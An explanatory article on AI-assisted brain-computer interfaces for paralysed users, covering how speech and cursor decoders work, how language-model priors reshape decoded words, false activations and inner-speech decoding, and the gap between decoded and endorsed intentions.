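# Decoded and endorsed intentions in brain-computer interface assistants

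## How an AI assistant works with a brain-computer interface

A brain-computer interface (BCI) records neural activity and turns it into commands, text, speech or movement. Its main users so far are people who cannot move or speak because of a spinal-cord injury, a stroke or a disease such as amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which destroys the nerve cells that control the muscles. Their brains still produce signals for moving a hand or saying a word. A trained model called a decoder maps the recorded signals to a probable word, movement or command.

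Developers increasingly add a layer of AI on top of the decoder that completes, interprets or carries out what it infers the user wants. A BCI with such a layer is a neural interface assistant. Unlike a phone's voice assistant, which works from spoken words, it works from brain activity. Some of that activity is noise, some is thought the person never meant to express, and some is a real impulse the person would reject on reflection. How an assistant could tell these apart from a plain request, and what it should do when it cannot, is partly an engineering problem and partly a question about what makes a desire someone's own.

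Few people have an implanted BCI. Scientific American's *Do Brain-Decoding Devices Threaten People's Privacy?*, a feature that *Nature* first ran in November 2025, counted roughly 90 people over two decades who had received one to control a computer, a robotic arm or a synthetic voice. No implanted BCI was approved for general clinical use at that time, so these people were trial volunteers. *How Many People Have Brain Implants?* (2026), by the industry tracker BCI Intel, put the number at about 100 in March 2026 and listed 21 patients for Neuralink and 10 for its competitor Synchron. The two counts are similar, though they may use different criteria.

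### One sentence from electrodes to screen

*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of a speech BCI in daily life. The participant was Casey Harrell, a man with ALS who also appears in NIH's *Brain-computer device helps man speak*. One of the sentences he produced at home was "can you turn on the air conditioning i am getting hot", which he rated as correctly decoded. The steps that produced it are fairly typical of how these systems work.

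In 2023 surgeons placed four small grids of 64 electrodes each in Harrell's speech motor cortex, a strip of the brain that helps control the lips, jaw, tongue and larynx. When he tries to say the sentence, the electrodes pick up voltage changes from nearby neurons. For each electrode, software measures how often the voltage crosses a threshold, which is a sign that a neuron has fired, and how much power the signal has in the frequency range of such firings. These two measurements from 256 electrodes give 512 numbers every 20 milliseconds.

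A neural network takes these numbers as input and, every 80 milliseconds, outputs a probability for each of the 39 phonemes of American English, for silence, and for a blank marker that helps align the neural data with the sounds. A language model then searches a vocabulary of more than 125,000 words for sequences that fit the likely phonemes and are probable in English. Words appear on the screen as Harrell tries to speak. When he stops, the system reprocesses the whole sentence and a large language model rescores the candidates, which takes a median of just under two seconds.

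Harrell then sees the text. He can correct and rate it by moving his eyes or a cursor. He can also have it read aloud by a synthetic voice modelled on his own voice before the illness, or have the software type it into whatever program is open on his computer. If he asks for the air conditioning, somebody in the room has to hear the request and turn it on, because this set-up does not.

The speech decoder runs continuously in the background, for up to 19 hours in a day. While Harrell is idle, it has to detect whether he has started trying to speak, which is a separate task from decoding his words.

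Cursor control works similarly but uses a different signal. The researchers first asked Harrell to try to move his right arm and hand as if he held a mouse, and to try to squeeze his fist to click. Every 10 milliseconds, the decoder turns the neural activity into a cursor velocity and a classification of "click" or "no click". To limit false clicks, the system acts only if "click" is more probable for a minimum share of a 70-millisecond window. Harrell can adjust that share, but he faces the same tradeoff as with every device of this kind, since a strict setting misses some real clicks and a loose one produces some he did not intend.

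### Attempted, imagined and inner

Attempted movement means trying to move a limb even though it will not respond, while imagined movement means picturing the movement without trying to make it. Synchron's users, for example, select items on a screen by imagining moving a foot. In practice the two are hard to tell apart. Card and colleagues describe Harrell's cursor signal as imagery although they had told him to attempt the movement, and Harrell later said that he had stopped thinking about his hand and moved the cursor by "intuition".

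People can also attempt speech in a range of ways. In attempted speech, the person tries to speak aloud despite the paralysis. Harrell first made what sound he could, then switched to moving his face without using his voice because it took less effort. His speed rose from about 30 to more than 50 words a minute. In tests with set sentences, he reached over 99 percent word accuracy with his voice and 96.5 percent without it.

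In inner speech, a person says words silently without trying to articulate them. *Brain-to-Language Decoding*, a survey by Yang, Duan and colleagues (2026), distinguishes this from attempted speech. It reserves "inner" for imagery without attempted execution, so an attempt to speak does not count as inner speech merely because nobody could confirm that the mouth moved. The distinction matters because trying to speak takes effort and a person can refrain from it, while most people find it much harder to refrain from thinking in words.

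Developers still have good reason to move along this range, since every reduction in effort helps a user who tires easily. Myle reports in *Neuralink's Brain Implant Turned Imagined Speech Into Audible Words* that the implant in Neuralink's VOICE trial turns imagined speech into sound. Researchers have directly tested whether a decoder built for attempted speech also picks up inner speech. Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany (2025), who are otherwise worried about AI models trained on brain data, point out that such systems cannot decode arbitrary thoughts without considerable cooperation and training from the user. The risk with a speech BCI is narrower and lies in the one channel that the user has spent months training the decoder to read.

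### How well speech devices work

Pat Bennett, a woman with ALS, reached 62 words a minute after four months of training, more than three times the previous record for a BCI, according to Stanford Medicine (2023). Harrell averages 56, but he maintained that speed over nearly two years and more than 3,800 hours at home with no researcher present. He had managed about six words a minute with a head-controlled mouse.

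Harrell's accuracy depends heavily on how it is measured. When researchers put a sentence on the screen and asked him to say it, the newest decoder got 99.2 percent of words right. Of the 183,060 sentences he produced for his own purposes, 53 percent came out entirely correct, 13 percent needed his correction, 26 percent were mostly correct, and about 8 percent, or some 14,000 sentences, were worse than that. The difference is partly due to scoring. Harrell often ran several sentences together, so a single error could lower the rating of a long utterance, and the researchers had asked him to mark a sentence down even for a missing plural. But Card and colleagues also say that free conversation, which an assistant would have to work from, was less reliable than the prompted tests.

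Two results from November 2026 show more recent progress. A team at the University of California, Davis, where Harrell's system also comes from, turned the brain signals of a 46-year-old man with ALS directly into intelligible speech, according to The Straits Times' *Brain implants give ALS patients the voice to speak and sing* (2026). In the same research, a 58-year-old woman who is a trained singer sang a musical scale. In Shanghai, a woman with ALS now communicates in Mandarin through two wireless implants, one of which reads the signals behind the language's tones. Inside BCI's *Shanghai team uses a second, tone-reading brain implant to decode Mandarin speech* (2026) gives her speed as about 80 characters a minute for attempted speech, at more than 95 percent accuracy, and about 110 for silent speech, at more than 90 percent. These speeds can't be compared directly with the English ones,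 which are measured in words. As in Harrell's results, silent speech was faster but slightly less accurate.

Harrell can look at his sentence before anyone hears it. Direct speech removes that chance because the voice sounds while the user is still speaking, a drawback that the accuracy figures don't measure.

### What the AI layer adds

The language model in Harrell's system is already a modest AI layer, since it fills in what the neural data leave open. It also makes errors hard to notice. Because it selects likely English, a decoding error tends to come out as a grammatical sentence that somebody might have said. For example, Harrell marked the decoded sentence "we were to understand or figure out in that moment" as plainly incorrect, but a reader would find it vague and have no reason to suspect a machine error.

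More ambitious layers do more of the work. An assistant can draft whole replies for the user to send, as the chatbot Grok does for one of Neuralink's volunteers. In shared-autonomy experiments, where user and machine both shape an action, the machine may plan a robotic arm's path from a rough signal of where it should go. With access to other software, an assistant could respond to Harrell's sentence about the air conditioning by finding the right unit, picking a temperature and switching it on. Matt Angle, who runs the BCI company Paradromics, told Scientific American that AI gives users an "interesting dial" between agency and speed. As speed is given more priority, more of the final action comes from the machine's prediction of what the user wanted.

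In March 2025, at a conference held by the chipmaker Nvidia, Synchron showed a film of an assistant that acts for its user. The user was Rodney Gorham, an Australian with ALS who cannot move his body or speak. His implant is a stent carrying electrodes, which doctors passed through the neck into a blood vessel beside the motor cortex. He wore an Apple headset, and *Watch Rodney, a paralyzed man control his home with tech from Synchron* (Buntz, 2025) describes a small Nvidia computer at his side. Gorham adjusted the lights, played music, and started a fan, a robot vacuum cleaner and an automatic pet feeder. He also sent a text message to his wife, according to Capital Brief.

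pharmaphorum's *Synchron, Nvidia showcase AI for brain-computer interfaces* described him as doing these things "using his thoughts". The company's own release, Synchron (2025), is more exact about who did what. Gorham moved around the display with his eyes, and the implant operated AssistiveTouch, an Apple accessibility feature. The neural signal therefore seems to have done roughly the job of a mouse click, while his gaze picked out the lamp or the feeder. An AI that takes account of the surroundings and anticipates what the user wants was a later step on Synchron's published plan, which ends in what the company calls "real-time intention-to-action". What the film does establish is that the output of a BCI can be an event in the house. If the fan starts by mistake, Gorham can stop it. He cannot call back a text message once his wife has read it.

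### A message to a brother

Suppose a paralysed man has a speech BCI with an assistant that can write and send messages, and he lets it send them without confirming each one. One night it sends an angry message to his brother. Harrell's system would not do this, because his text stays on the screen until he chooses to use it. The man in this example has given up that step to communicate faster. The message could have come about in three ways.

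In version A, the man was lying awake and not speaking, aloud or in his head. The decoder classified noise in the recording as speech, and the language model turned it into a fluent sentence. This was a misreading, because the decoded intention (the word, movement or goal that the decoder rates most probable given the neural data and the context) matched nothing he had in mind.

In version B, the words were his own. He was silently rehearsing what he wished he had said in a quarrel, not planning to send it to anyone. The decoder got every word right, but the assistant mistook the rehearsal for an instruction and released it.

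Version C has no error of that sort at all. The man was furious, composed the message, and meant it to go. But he would reject the act on reflection, and he had said so before: on a calmer day he had told the assistant that he did not want to write to his brother in anger at night. He intended to send the message, yet sending it was not an endorsed intention, one that he stands behind or would stand behind on reflection. The gap is an unendorsed act. (Harrell's menu contains a very crude relative of the man's instruction, a profanity filter that he can switch on and off.)

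The brother receives the same message in all three versions, and the assistant's log could look the same too, showing a high-probability sentence sent at two in the morning. Better electrodes and more training data would make version A rarer, but they would not prevent B or C, which can occur even with a perfectly accurate decoder.

The usual test of a speech BCI cannot reveal this. In a copy task, the researcher gives the participant a sentence to say, so nobody needs to ask whether he meant to share it or stands by it. Harrell's ratings at home have a similar limit. He could rate a sentence as correct, wrong by one word, mostly correct or incorrect, but he had no option for a sentence with the right words that he had never meant to show.

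A better decoder might also detect whether the man was rehearsing or trying to speak, which could prevent many cases like version B. This would be a second measurement with its own errors, and a high score for decoding words does not measure how well the decoder makes this distinction. It would not be enough for version C, because the man really was trying to send the message. The best evidence against sending it was something he had said on another day, and a recording of his brain that night might not contain any trace of it.

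## What a decoded intention is

A decoder can only select from the outputs its developers defined. The decoded intention is the one it scores as most probable given the neural signal and the context. For speech, context usually means the neighbouring words and the general statistics of English, though an assistant could also use the time of day or the recipient's name.

This definition does not include wanting. The word "intention" comes from training, when researchers pair stretches of neural activity with labels such as "hot" or "click", and each label means whatever the person was doing when the researchers recorded the examples for it.

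### Where the labels come from

Pat Bennett's speech decoder learned from sentences she had not chosen. *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* (Willett, Kunz and colleagues, 2023) reports that a monitor showed her 260 to 480 sentences on each test day and signalled when to start speaking. The researchers then trained a network to produce each sentence's phonemes from the neural activity that followed the signal. By the last day they had 10,850 sentences. *Do Speech BCIs Need Larger Models?* (2026) describes two benchmark datasets for speech decoders, one from Bennett and one from another participant. Both consist of prompted sentences attempted after a cue.

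The label "tired" therefore stands for Bennett's brain activity when she tries to say "tired" in response to a prompt on a screen. Researchers can safely assume that a cooperative volunteer is trying, but the label doesn't indicate whether she wanted anyone to hear the word.

The assumption is easier to see with cursors. A paralysed user makes no movement to measure, so researchers have to infer the intended one, as *Neuroprosthetic Decoder Training as Imitation Learning* explains. They usually put a target on the screen and assume that the user wants to reach it. *Closed-loop error damping in human BCI using pre-error motor cortex activity* defines "motor intent" as the position of the target minus the position of the cursor, and calls this a heuristic proxy. The ReFIT method changes the training data to fit the assumption. In *Cortical Decoding of Individual Finger Group Motions Using ReFIT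 Kalman Filter*, monkeys first moved a virtual hand with a rough decoder. The researchers then turned every decoded velocity to point at the target, set it to zero inside the target, and retrained the decoder on the result. They assumed that the subject "always intends to move the virtual hand toward the target", which is reasonable when the target is the only thing to aim for.

In some systems the label comes from a language model. Neural recordings drift over days and weeks, so decoders need regular retraining. In *Plug-and-Play Stability for Intracortical Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Fan, Hahn and colleagues (2023) used language models to correct the text that a man with a spinal-cord injury produced by attempted handwriting, then retrained the decoder with the corrected text as the label. This kept accuracy at about 94 percent over 403 days without pausing for calibration. The man was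 copying sentences from a screen, so the researchers could check the corrections, but in free use there would be no original to check them against. If the language model kept replacing one of his unusual phrases with a common one, retraining could teach the decoder to translate his signal for the unusual phrase into the common one.

The same dependence on prompts affects how people report accuracy. Constantin (2026), in *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy*, applies the 99 percent figure from Casey Harrell's prompted tests to his two years of independent use. Paradromics (2026) announced in September that the first user of its implant had gone beyond copying to answer open-ended questions and talk to her grandchildren on the phone. This use is closer to what users need, but there is no reference text to score it against, so only she can judge whether the words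 were right.

### How context changes the answer

Speech decoders combine the signal with the context by a version of Bayes' rule:

P(words | signal) ∝ P(signal | words) × P(words)

The first factor on the right is how well the signal fits each candidate. The second, called the prior, is how probable the words are before anyone looks at the signal. The symbol ∝ means the products must still be scaled to add up to one.

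Suppose the man writing to his brother tries to say "i am tired of you", and the device has decoded every word except the last. The signal fits "you" twice as well as "this", but the language model rates "tired of this" nine times as probable as "tired of you".

| Candidate | Fit to the signal | Prior | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "tired of this" | 1 | 9 | 9 | 9/11, about 82% |
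| "tired of you" | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2/11, about 18% |

The device writes "this". Using the signal alone, it would have written "you", which the signal gives a probability of two thirds. The signal would have to favour "you" by more than nine to one to outweigh the prior.

Relying on the prior usually gives the right word. If both ratios are accurate, nine in eleven people who produce this evidence mean "this". But the prior works against someone who means the less common word, and an assistant that learned its prior from the man's own messages would make it even harder for him to write something out of character. He might be glad the next morning that the message said "this", but the device would still have misread him, because it ranked the words by how common they are and had no measure of which ones he would endorse.

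Developers can also adjust how much the prior counts. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Confidence-Ordering Reversal under Contextual Priors in Neural Decoding*, raise it to a power α before multiplying. An α of 0 removes the prior's effect, and an α of 1 gives the calculation above. In the brother's case, an α of 2 would raise the probability of "this" to about 98 percent, and an α of 0.5 would lower it to 60 percent. *Integrating Language Models into Listened and Imagined Speech Decoding from MEG* (2026) compared weights on the language model in 13 trained musicians with two poems, and found that the best weight was higher for imagined speech than for heard speech. That makes sense for accuracy, since context helps more when the signal is weak. It also means a device reading faint imagined speech would take more of each sentence from the model.

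Bennett's decoded words came mostly from her neural signal. Before any language model was applied, her decoder got 19.7 percent of phonemes wrong, and Willett and colleagues point out that the raw sequences were often sensible. Khanday (2026), in *End-to-End Intracortical Speech Decoding from Neural Activity*, used no external language model and got 23.8 percent of characters wrong. But the prior has a large effect on the final text. When Willett and colleagues cut Bennett's vocabulary from 125,000 words to 50, her word errors fell from 23.8 to 9.1 percent because the device had fewer words to confuse. Her signal had not improved, since her phoneme errors rose slightly, to 21.4 percent. *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) warns that a poorly constrained prior may make the output more fluent but less faithful to what the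 user intended.

An obvious safeguard is to have the assistant check with the user whenever the combined probability is low, but Zhang and Liu found that confidence can be misleading when the decoder initially ranks the right answer far down its list. Their decoder used recordings of people listening to speech to pick the clip they had heard from 1,464 candidates. Adding context raised its accuracy from 44 to 59 percent, and higher confidence generally went with correct answers. Among the cases the decoder had got wrong before it used context, those where the right clip had ranked second or third followed this pattern, with context correcting 42 percent of the least confident quarter and 84 percent of the most confident. Where the right clip had ranked between 21st and 50th, the pattern reversed, and context corrected 1.37 percent of the least confident quarter and 0.55 percent of the most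 confident.

When the right answer starts far behind on the neural score, most of its contextual support goes to closing the gap, so it can win only narrowly, whereas one wrong answer can end up far ahead of another. Nearly half of the remaining errors started below 20th place. Zhang and Liu got better results by keeping the neural and contextual scores separate. Their decoder could then offer a shortlist 74.5 percent of the time instead of 56.7 percent, and the shortlist still contained the right clip in 92 percent of cases. They worked offline with heard speech, so the numbers may not carry over to an implant. But the same arithmetic applies wherever a developer adds a prior to a neural score, and an assistant that receives only "82 percent" cannot detect that the neural signal favored a different answer.

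### Plans, present intentions and motor commands

So far "intention" has meant something like "the word he was trying to say". Philosophers of action use it for several states. Alfred Mele distinguished distal intentions, which are plans for later, from proximal intentions to act now, and Michael Bratman similarly distinguished future-directed from present-directed intentions. Pacherie (2008) proposed a model with a third level, the motor intention, which specifies the movement itself.

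The message to the brother involves all three levels. The man's resolution not to write in anger at night is a distal intention, his decision to send these words now is a proximal one, and the commands for his lips and tongue belong to the motor level. Mylopoulos and Pacherie (2019), in *Intentions*, argue that a distal intention not only starts an action but also serves to check, as the action unfolds, that it fits the person's reasons for it. That check failed in version C of the story, where he meant to send the message but would reject it on reflection.

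Current speech BCIs record mostly at the motor level. Bennett's decoder tended to confuse phonemes that the mouth forms similarly. How similar consonants were to one another in her neural activity also correlated at 0.61 with the movements of a healthy speaker's mouth. Willett and colleagues had placed two of her four electrode grids in area 44, a part of Broca's area that earlier research had linked to higher-order aspects of speech, but they could decode almost nothing about speech from it, with accuracy below 12 percent.

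A recording can be ambiguous even at the motor level, because motor representations also form when people imagine an action or watch someone else perform it. Mylopoulos and Pacherie therefore use the term "motor intention" only for representations whose function is to produce the action. Brozzo, in *Motor Intentions*, objects that some of these states do not qualify as intentions. For example, a person may have no conscious access to them, and they may not connect with the person's other beliefs and plans. Mylopoulos and Pacherie reply that the higher levels control the motor level by setting its goals and correcting it during the action. This reply is plausible for someone moving a hand, but less reassuring for a BCI, which may carry out a motor command before the higher levels have had time to correct it.

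*Intention Concepts and Brain-Machine Interfacing* (Thinnes-Elker, Iljina and colleagues, 2012) applies these distinctions to devices. A wheelchair should respond differently to an intention to turn right immediately and an intention to turn right next Wednesday. A smoker may reach for a cigarette without having decided to, and a robotic arm that completed the reach might act against her intention not to smoke. But people also rely on such automatic actions, for example when driving, and Thinnes-Elker and colleagues see no general rule for which of them a device should carry out.

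They also separate what a person aims at from what he merely foresees. A man who reaches for bread behind his coffee cup knows that he may knock the cup over, but a device should not treat the spill as part of his goal. They also distinguish an intention from an urge. Someone with a bionic arm may feel like punching a rude acquaintance or scratching a mosquito bite without intending to do either.

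These are good requirements for a device, but in 2012 neuroscientists knew too little about intention to meet them. Thinnes-Elker and colleagues pooled 22 brain-imaging studies of intention, with 303 peaks of activity scattered across the brain, and found only two clusters that recurred reliably. Both were in the supplementary motor area, a region involved in preparing movements. They suspected this was partly because researchers had studied different kinds of intention under a single name. Even if a device could distinguish urges from intentions as they proposed, it would not stop the angry message, because the man did intend to send it. He did not endorse that intention, and endorsement needs a separate account.

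### Reading a goal instead of a movement

Electrodes can pick up signals somewhat more abstract than a motor command, such as the goal of a movement. In *NI-ACT*, Li, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether a robot could work out a movement by itself when given only a goal decoded from the brain. They paired a simulated robot arm with public recordings from earlier experiments in which three monkeys made reaching movements. The system read a short stretch of neural activity once, turned it into a code for the direction of the reach, and left the grasp to a policy that used camera images.

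Li and colleagues tested whether the robot was just responding to the scene. Each layout had three coloured cubes, and the training data showed the robot grasping each of them in turn, so the picture alone gave a one-in-three chance of choosing correctly. With the matching neural signal, the robot lifted the right cube in 27 of 30 new scenes. When they swapped in a signal from a reach in another direction, the robot never lifted the original cube. In 16 of those swaps, there was a different cube in the new direction. The robot lifted that cube in 13 of them and lifted nothing in the other three.

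They then compared two brain areas in one monkey. Most of its trials included a barrier or distractor, so its hand often started in a different direction from the final one. Before the cue to move, a decoder identified which of seven directions was the goal 59 percent of the time from premotor cortex, which helps prepare movements, and 31 percent of the time from primary motor cortex, which is more involved in carrying them out. Premotor signals from around the start of the movement produced successful grasps in 102 of 132 scenes (77 percent), compared with 70 (53 percent) for primary motor signals. Li and colleagues conclude that premotor cortex encodes where the reach will end, while primary motor cortex follows the ongoing movement. The difference is one of degree, since they could still decode the goal from primary motor cortex 85 percent of the time once the hand was moving.

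For an assistant, decoding a goal is an advance on decoding each movement, because a goal is closer to a proximal intention. But the test had no live user. The monkeys never saw the robot or the cubes, so the "intended" cube was just the one that lay in the direction of an earlier reach. The comparison between areas rests on one session with one animal, and the signal carried only a direction, not the object's identity. The system also held the goal fixed for the whole attempt, which could last about 23 seconds, so a person who changed their mind after the first second could not have redirected the robot through the neural channel.

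### Whether better electrodes would close the gap

Better recordings would close part of the gap. Willett and colleagues found offline that doubling the number of electrodes cut word errors by 43 percent. If the trend held, three doublings would take Bennett's error rate from 23.8 to about 4.4 percent, roughly that of ordinary speech recognition, though they caution that nobody knows how far it will continue. A sharper signal would also help the man with the brother. If it favoured "you" by 30 to 1 instead of 2 to 1, the device would write "you" with a probability of 77 percent, even with the same prior.

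In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, Jiang (2026) distinguishes three things that people tend to lump together as bandwidth. Recording capacity is how much neural activity a device can pick up, which depends on the number of electrodes, their coverage and their resolution. Decodable states are the differences in that activity that a model can tell apart. Confirmed or authorised expression is what the user recognises and releases as their own. More recording capacity usually yields more decodable states, but confirmed expression does not increase as much, because many of those states correspond to words the user considered and dropped, or actions they prepared and then cancelled.

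The article makes a conceptual argument without new experiments, and it leaves open how fast people form inner plans. But it draws on a survey by the neuroscientists Zheng and Meister, who estimated that people make task-relevant choices at about 10 bits a second, whether they are typing, moving or remembering. If users confirm intentions at roughly that rate, adding electrodes will eventually produce candidate intentions faster than users can approve them.

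A decoder is also limited by its training labels. If it learned from cued sentences, it will sort brain activity into those sentences, however many channels the device has. Researchers could add a class for "wants this sent", but they would need examples from the user's own reports. If they asked the man in version C at the moment of sending, he would say yes, and a device that predicted his answer perfectly would send the message. Asking him the next day would produce a more useful label, but it would depend partly on reflection that had not yet happened when his brain activity was recorded.

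## Output the user did not mean to release

An unintended activation is device output that the user did not mean to trigger. Versions A and B of the message to the brother are examples. In A the decoder turned noise into a sentence, and in B the assistant released words the man was only rehearsing. Version C is not an example, because he meant to send the message.

A keyboard produces little unintended output because it does nothing until somebody presses a key. When a BCI is always on, it picks up neural activity whether or not the user wants anything, so its software must repeatedly determine whether the latest activity contains a command.

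Designers of gaze-controlled computers faced the same problem decades ago. People move their eyes to see, so if the computer treats every look as a click, they cannot inspect a button without pressing it. Robert Jacob, a computer scientist who built gaze interfaces around 1990, called this the Midas touch problem, after the king who turned everything he touched to gold, including his food.

The common remedy is a dwell time. Casey Harrell's home system uses eye tracking for its menus, and Card and colleagues set it to press a button only after he has looked at it for 0.5 to 1 second. Some errors still occur. Harrell told the researchers that he selected the wrong accuracy rating, by gaze or cursor, on fewer than 1 percent of sentences, which could be as many as 1,800 of 183,060. A dwell time is less useful for inner speech, because a sentence someone rehearses in his head can last as long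 as one he wants to send.

### A small error rate over a whole day

Suppose a device checks once a second, for 16 waking hours, whether its user is giving a command. That makes 57,600 checks. If the device wrongly detects a command in 0.1 percent of them, it produces about 58 unintended activations a day. Suppose also that the user gives 200 real commands and the device catches 95 percent of them, or 190. The unintended share of everything the device does is then:

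58 / (58 + 190) ≈ 23%

Nearly a quarter of the device's actions are unintended, even though it errs only once in a thousand checks, because almost all the checks happen when the user wants nothing. The share is higher for someone who uses the same device less. With 20 commands a day and 19 detected, 58 of 77 activations, or 75 percent, would be unintended. Limiting unintended activations to one a day would require an error rate of one in 57,600 checks, or about 0.0017 percent.

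### Clicks in the laboratory and at home

The assumed rate of 0.1 percent is realistic for a click detector. Candrea, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *A click-based electrocorticographic brain-computer interface...*, tested one in a 61-year-old man with ALS who had 128 electrodes on the surface of his brain. He clicked by attempting a brief grasp, and spelled by clicking when the row or letter he wanted lit up. The software classified his recent brain activity as "grasp" or "rest" ten times a second and clicked only if enough of the last seven classifications were "grasp".

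When all seven had to agree, the detector detected 94.9 percent of his grasps and made a median of 1.74 false clicks an hour. When only four had to agree, it detected 97.8 percent and made 6.03 false clicks an hour. With nine or fewer sessions at each setting, the difference in false clicks was not statistically significant. The man preferred the four-of-seven setting, which also shortened the delay before a click appeared from 0.93 to 0.68 seconds.

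The 0.1 percent in the example corresponds to 3.6 false activations an hour, which is between the rates at his two settings. Over 16 hours, his rates would add up to about 28 and 96 false clicks. False clicks did little harm while he was spelling, because he was making about 11 correct clicks a minute and fewer than 1 percent of all clicks were false. If the same detector ran through an afternoon when he rarely clicked on purpose, a larger share of its clicks would be false. This is an extrapolation, since Candrea and colleagues worked in a laboratory with a man who could still partly close his fingers, and the detector might produce more or fewer false clicks when the user is idle.

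More training data may not prevent unintended clicks. In a simulation, Candrea and colleagues retrained the click detector on all earlier spelling sessions before testing it on the next. The share of grasps it detected rose from 97.3 to 99.1 percent, but false clicks also rose, from about 9 to 38 an hour.

The longest record of home use comes from a woman with ALS in the Netherlands, who used a click implant for about seven years. Vansteensel, Leinders and colleagues (2024), in *Longevity of a Brain-Computer Interface for Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis*, could not report how often it misfired at home. At her request, the logs left out her messages, the applications she used and the accuracy of her clicks. Her request was reasonable, but such privacy makes it hard to measure unintended activations in the home, where they matter most.

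Her history shows what happens when other people stop trusting the output. In September 2020 the researchers added a night mode, and for the next 11 months she had the system on for 20 to 24 hours a day, mainly to call a caregiver. The caregiver then asked yes-or-no questions, which she answered with the corner of her mouth, the last movement she could control. As that movement became harder to read, caregivers grew unsure whether she had meant to call at all. Night use ended in October 2022, and all use had ended by March 2023. Her clicks had also become less accurate during research visits, probably because of the disease. But caregivers had for years used her mouth movements to check her calls, and without them they could not tell a false call from a real one.

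There is less evidence about newer speech implants. Harrell's sentence ratings cannot be used to calculate a false-activation rate, because "incorrect" covers both garbled attempts and sentences he never attempted. An earlier evaluation found his decoder highly reliable, but he had not been trying to speak in a small percentage of the trials where it detected speech. Schippers, Vansteensel and colleagues cite that result in *Don't put words in my mouth* (2025) as a reason to look for the causes of false activations.

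### Words the user hears

One cause of unintended output is other people talking. Listening to speech activates part of the same cortex that speech BCIs read, so Schippers and colleagues tested whether a decoder for spoken syllables would respond to heard ones. Five epilepsy patients with electrodes in place for treatment said the syllables "do, re, mi, fa, so, la, ti" and also watched and listened to a woman saying them. The researchers trained a decoder on the speaking task, then ran it on the listening task, where any detected syllable was an error.

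The decoder mistook an average of 37 percent of the heard syllables for spoken ones, ranging from 4 to 93 percent across the five people. Its error rate in the pauses of the speaking task was below 1 percent. The decoder also made many errors in the pauses of the listening task, so part of the increase came from drift between recordings. After the researchers corrected for drift, it still mistook an average of 21 percent of the heard syllables for spoken ones. A decoder trained on silently mouthed syllables, which are closer to what a paralysed user would produce, averaged 16 percent after the same correction, but this was no longer significantly higher than its error rate in the listening pauses.

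These percentages show that a test in a quiet room can miss an important source of errors. They also suggest that unintended activations would cluster in conversation, where a stray sentence is most likely to cause confusion, rather than spread evenly over the day as the calculation above assumes. They cannot be used to predict the error rate of an implant like Harrell's, because the participants could all speak and the researchers decoded isolated syllables offline.

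This problem looks fixable. A classifier trained on examples of speaking, listening and rest could tell them apart with over 90 percent accuracy, compared with about 68 percent by chance. Developers could run such a classifier before the word decoder.

### Words the user thinks

Inner speech is harder to separate, because it comes from the user and may contain the exact words he would say aloud. The main evidence comes from *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (Kunz, Krasa and colleagues, 2025). The four participants were Pat Bennett, Harrell, a woman who had had a brainstem stroke, and a man with ALS who could move only his eyes.

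The participants first tried to say, imagined, heard and read seven short words. In most regions that responded, each word produced a similar pattern of activity in every condition, but the patterns were weaker for inner speech. In the most informative part of Bennett's cortex, the patterns for different imagined words were about half as far apart as those for attempted words.

Kunz and colleagues then built a real-time decoder for inner speech. Bennett, Harrell and the stroke survivor silently said sentences shown on a screen, and with a 50-word vocabulary the decoder got 14 to 33 percent of words wrong. Harrell and the stroke survivor also tried a 125,000-word vocabulary, and the decoder got 26 to 54 percent of words wrong on tests of 15 to 29 sentences. In a separate offline analysis, decoders trained only on attempted speech also recovered inner speech better than chance in all three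 people, so a device can pick up some inner speech even if nobody designed it to.

In these tests the participants were thinking words on request. To find out whether private inner speech could also be decoded, the researchers gave them tasks that people tend to solve by talking to themselves, without telling them to. In one, Bennett memorised a sequence of three arrows, such as up, right, up, and then moved a joystick in those directions. From the activity in her speech cortex while she waited, the researchers could tell above chance which arrow was in each position. They could not do so when she remembered only one arrow, or when she memorised the same kind of sequence as a drawn line. The signal was stronger when they asked her to remember the arrows in words than when she remembered them as a picture. In the stroke survivor, the effect was weaker and appeared only once she had started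 to respond.

In another task, Harrell and the stroke survivor silently counted shapes of one colour in a crowded grid. The decoder could output only the numbers from one to twenty and selected each one independently, so it had no built-in tendency to count upwards. The decoded numbers still rose by an average of 0.48 per step for Harrell and 0.33 for the stroke survivor, compared with 1 for a perfect transcript of someone counting in ones.

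These results show that the electrodes pick up private inner speech, but not that a device can transcribe it. When Kunz and colleagues asked the same two people to think of a film quotation or the words of a song, the decoder produced mostly gibberish with an occasional plausible phrase. It also produced about five words per trial when the participants were trying to clear their minds. The researchers chose not to publish the decoded text, partly for privacy and partly because they could not tell whether it matched what anyone had thought, a problem an assistant would also have.

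### The difference between thinking and trying

The patterns for attempted and inner speech are similar in shape, but they lie in different places. Kunz and colleagues mixed attempts and inner speech at random within a session, so that slow drift in the recording could not explain the difference. They averaged the neural activity for all seven attempted words into one point, c(attempted), and did the same for inner speech, c(inner). The line between the two points gives what they call the motor-intent dimension:

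v = (c(attempted) − c(inner)) / ‖c(attempted) − c(inner)‖

The denominator scales v to length 1. The dot product x · v then measures how far any new stretch of activity x lies in the direction of attempted speech. When the researchers removed this component from the recordings, a decoder identified the words about as well as before, but it confused attempted and inner speech much more often. The component therefore mainly carries information about whether the person is trying to speak.

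The separation also appeared in the man who could move only his eyes. Neither his attempts nor his inner speech produced any visible movement, so the difference could not have come from his lips or breath. For version B of the story, this means a device has some physical basis for distinguishing rehearsal from an attempt to speak, though the separation does not reveal what the attempt is for. A man might mouth his side of a quarrel, trying to say every word, without wanting anyone to receive it.

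### Starting, steering and stopping

Writing on the philosophy of BCIs, Steffen Steinert and colleagues distinguished three kinds of user control. Executory control is control over which action starts, and whether and when it starts. Guidance control is control over how the action then unfolds. Veto control is the power to stop an output before or while it happens. A person who orders a robotic arm to fetch a cup and then only watches has executory control without guidance control.

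van Stuijvenberg, Samlal and colleagues (2024), in *The ethical significance of user-control in AI-driven speech-BCIs*, apply these ideas to speech. Executory control protects the voluntariness of what a user says, and an unintended activation is a failure of it. Guidance control matters because people often work out what they mean while they are talking. A language model that fills in a half-formed thought takes over some of that work, which raises the separate question of whether the words are the user's own.

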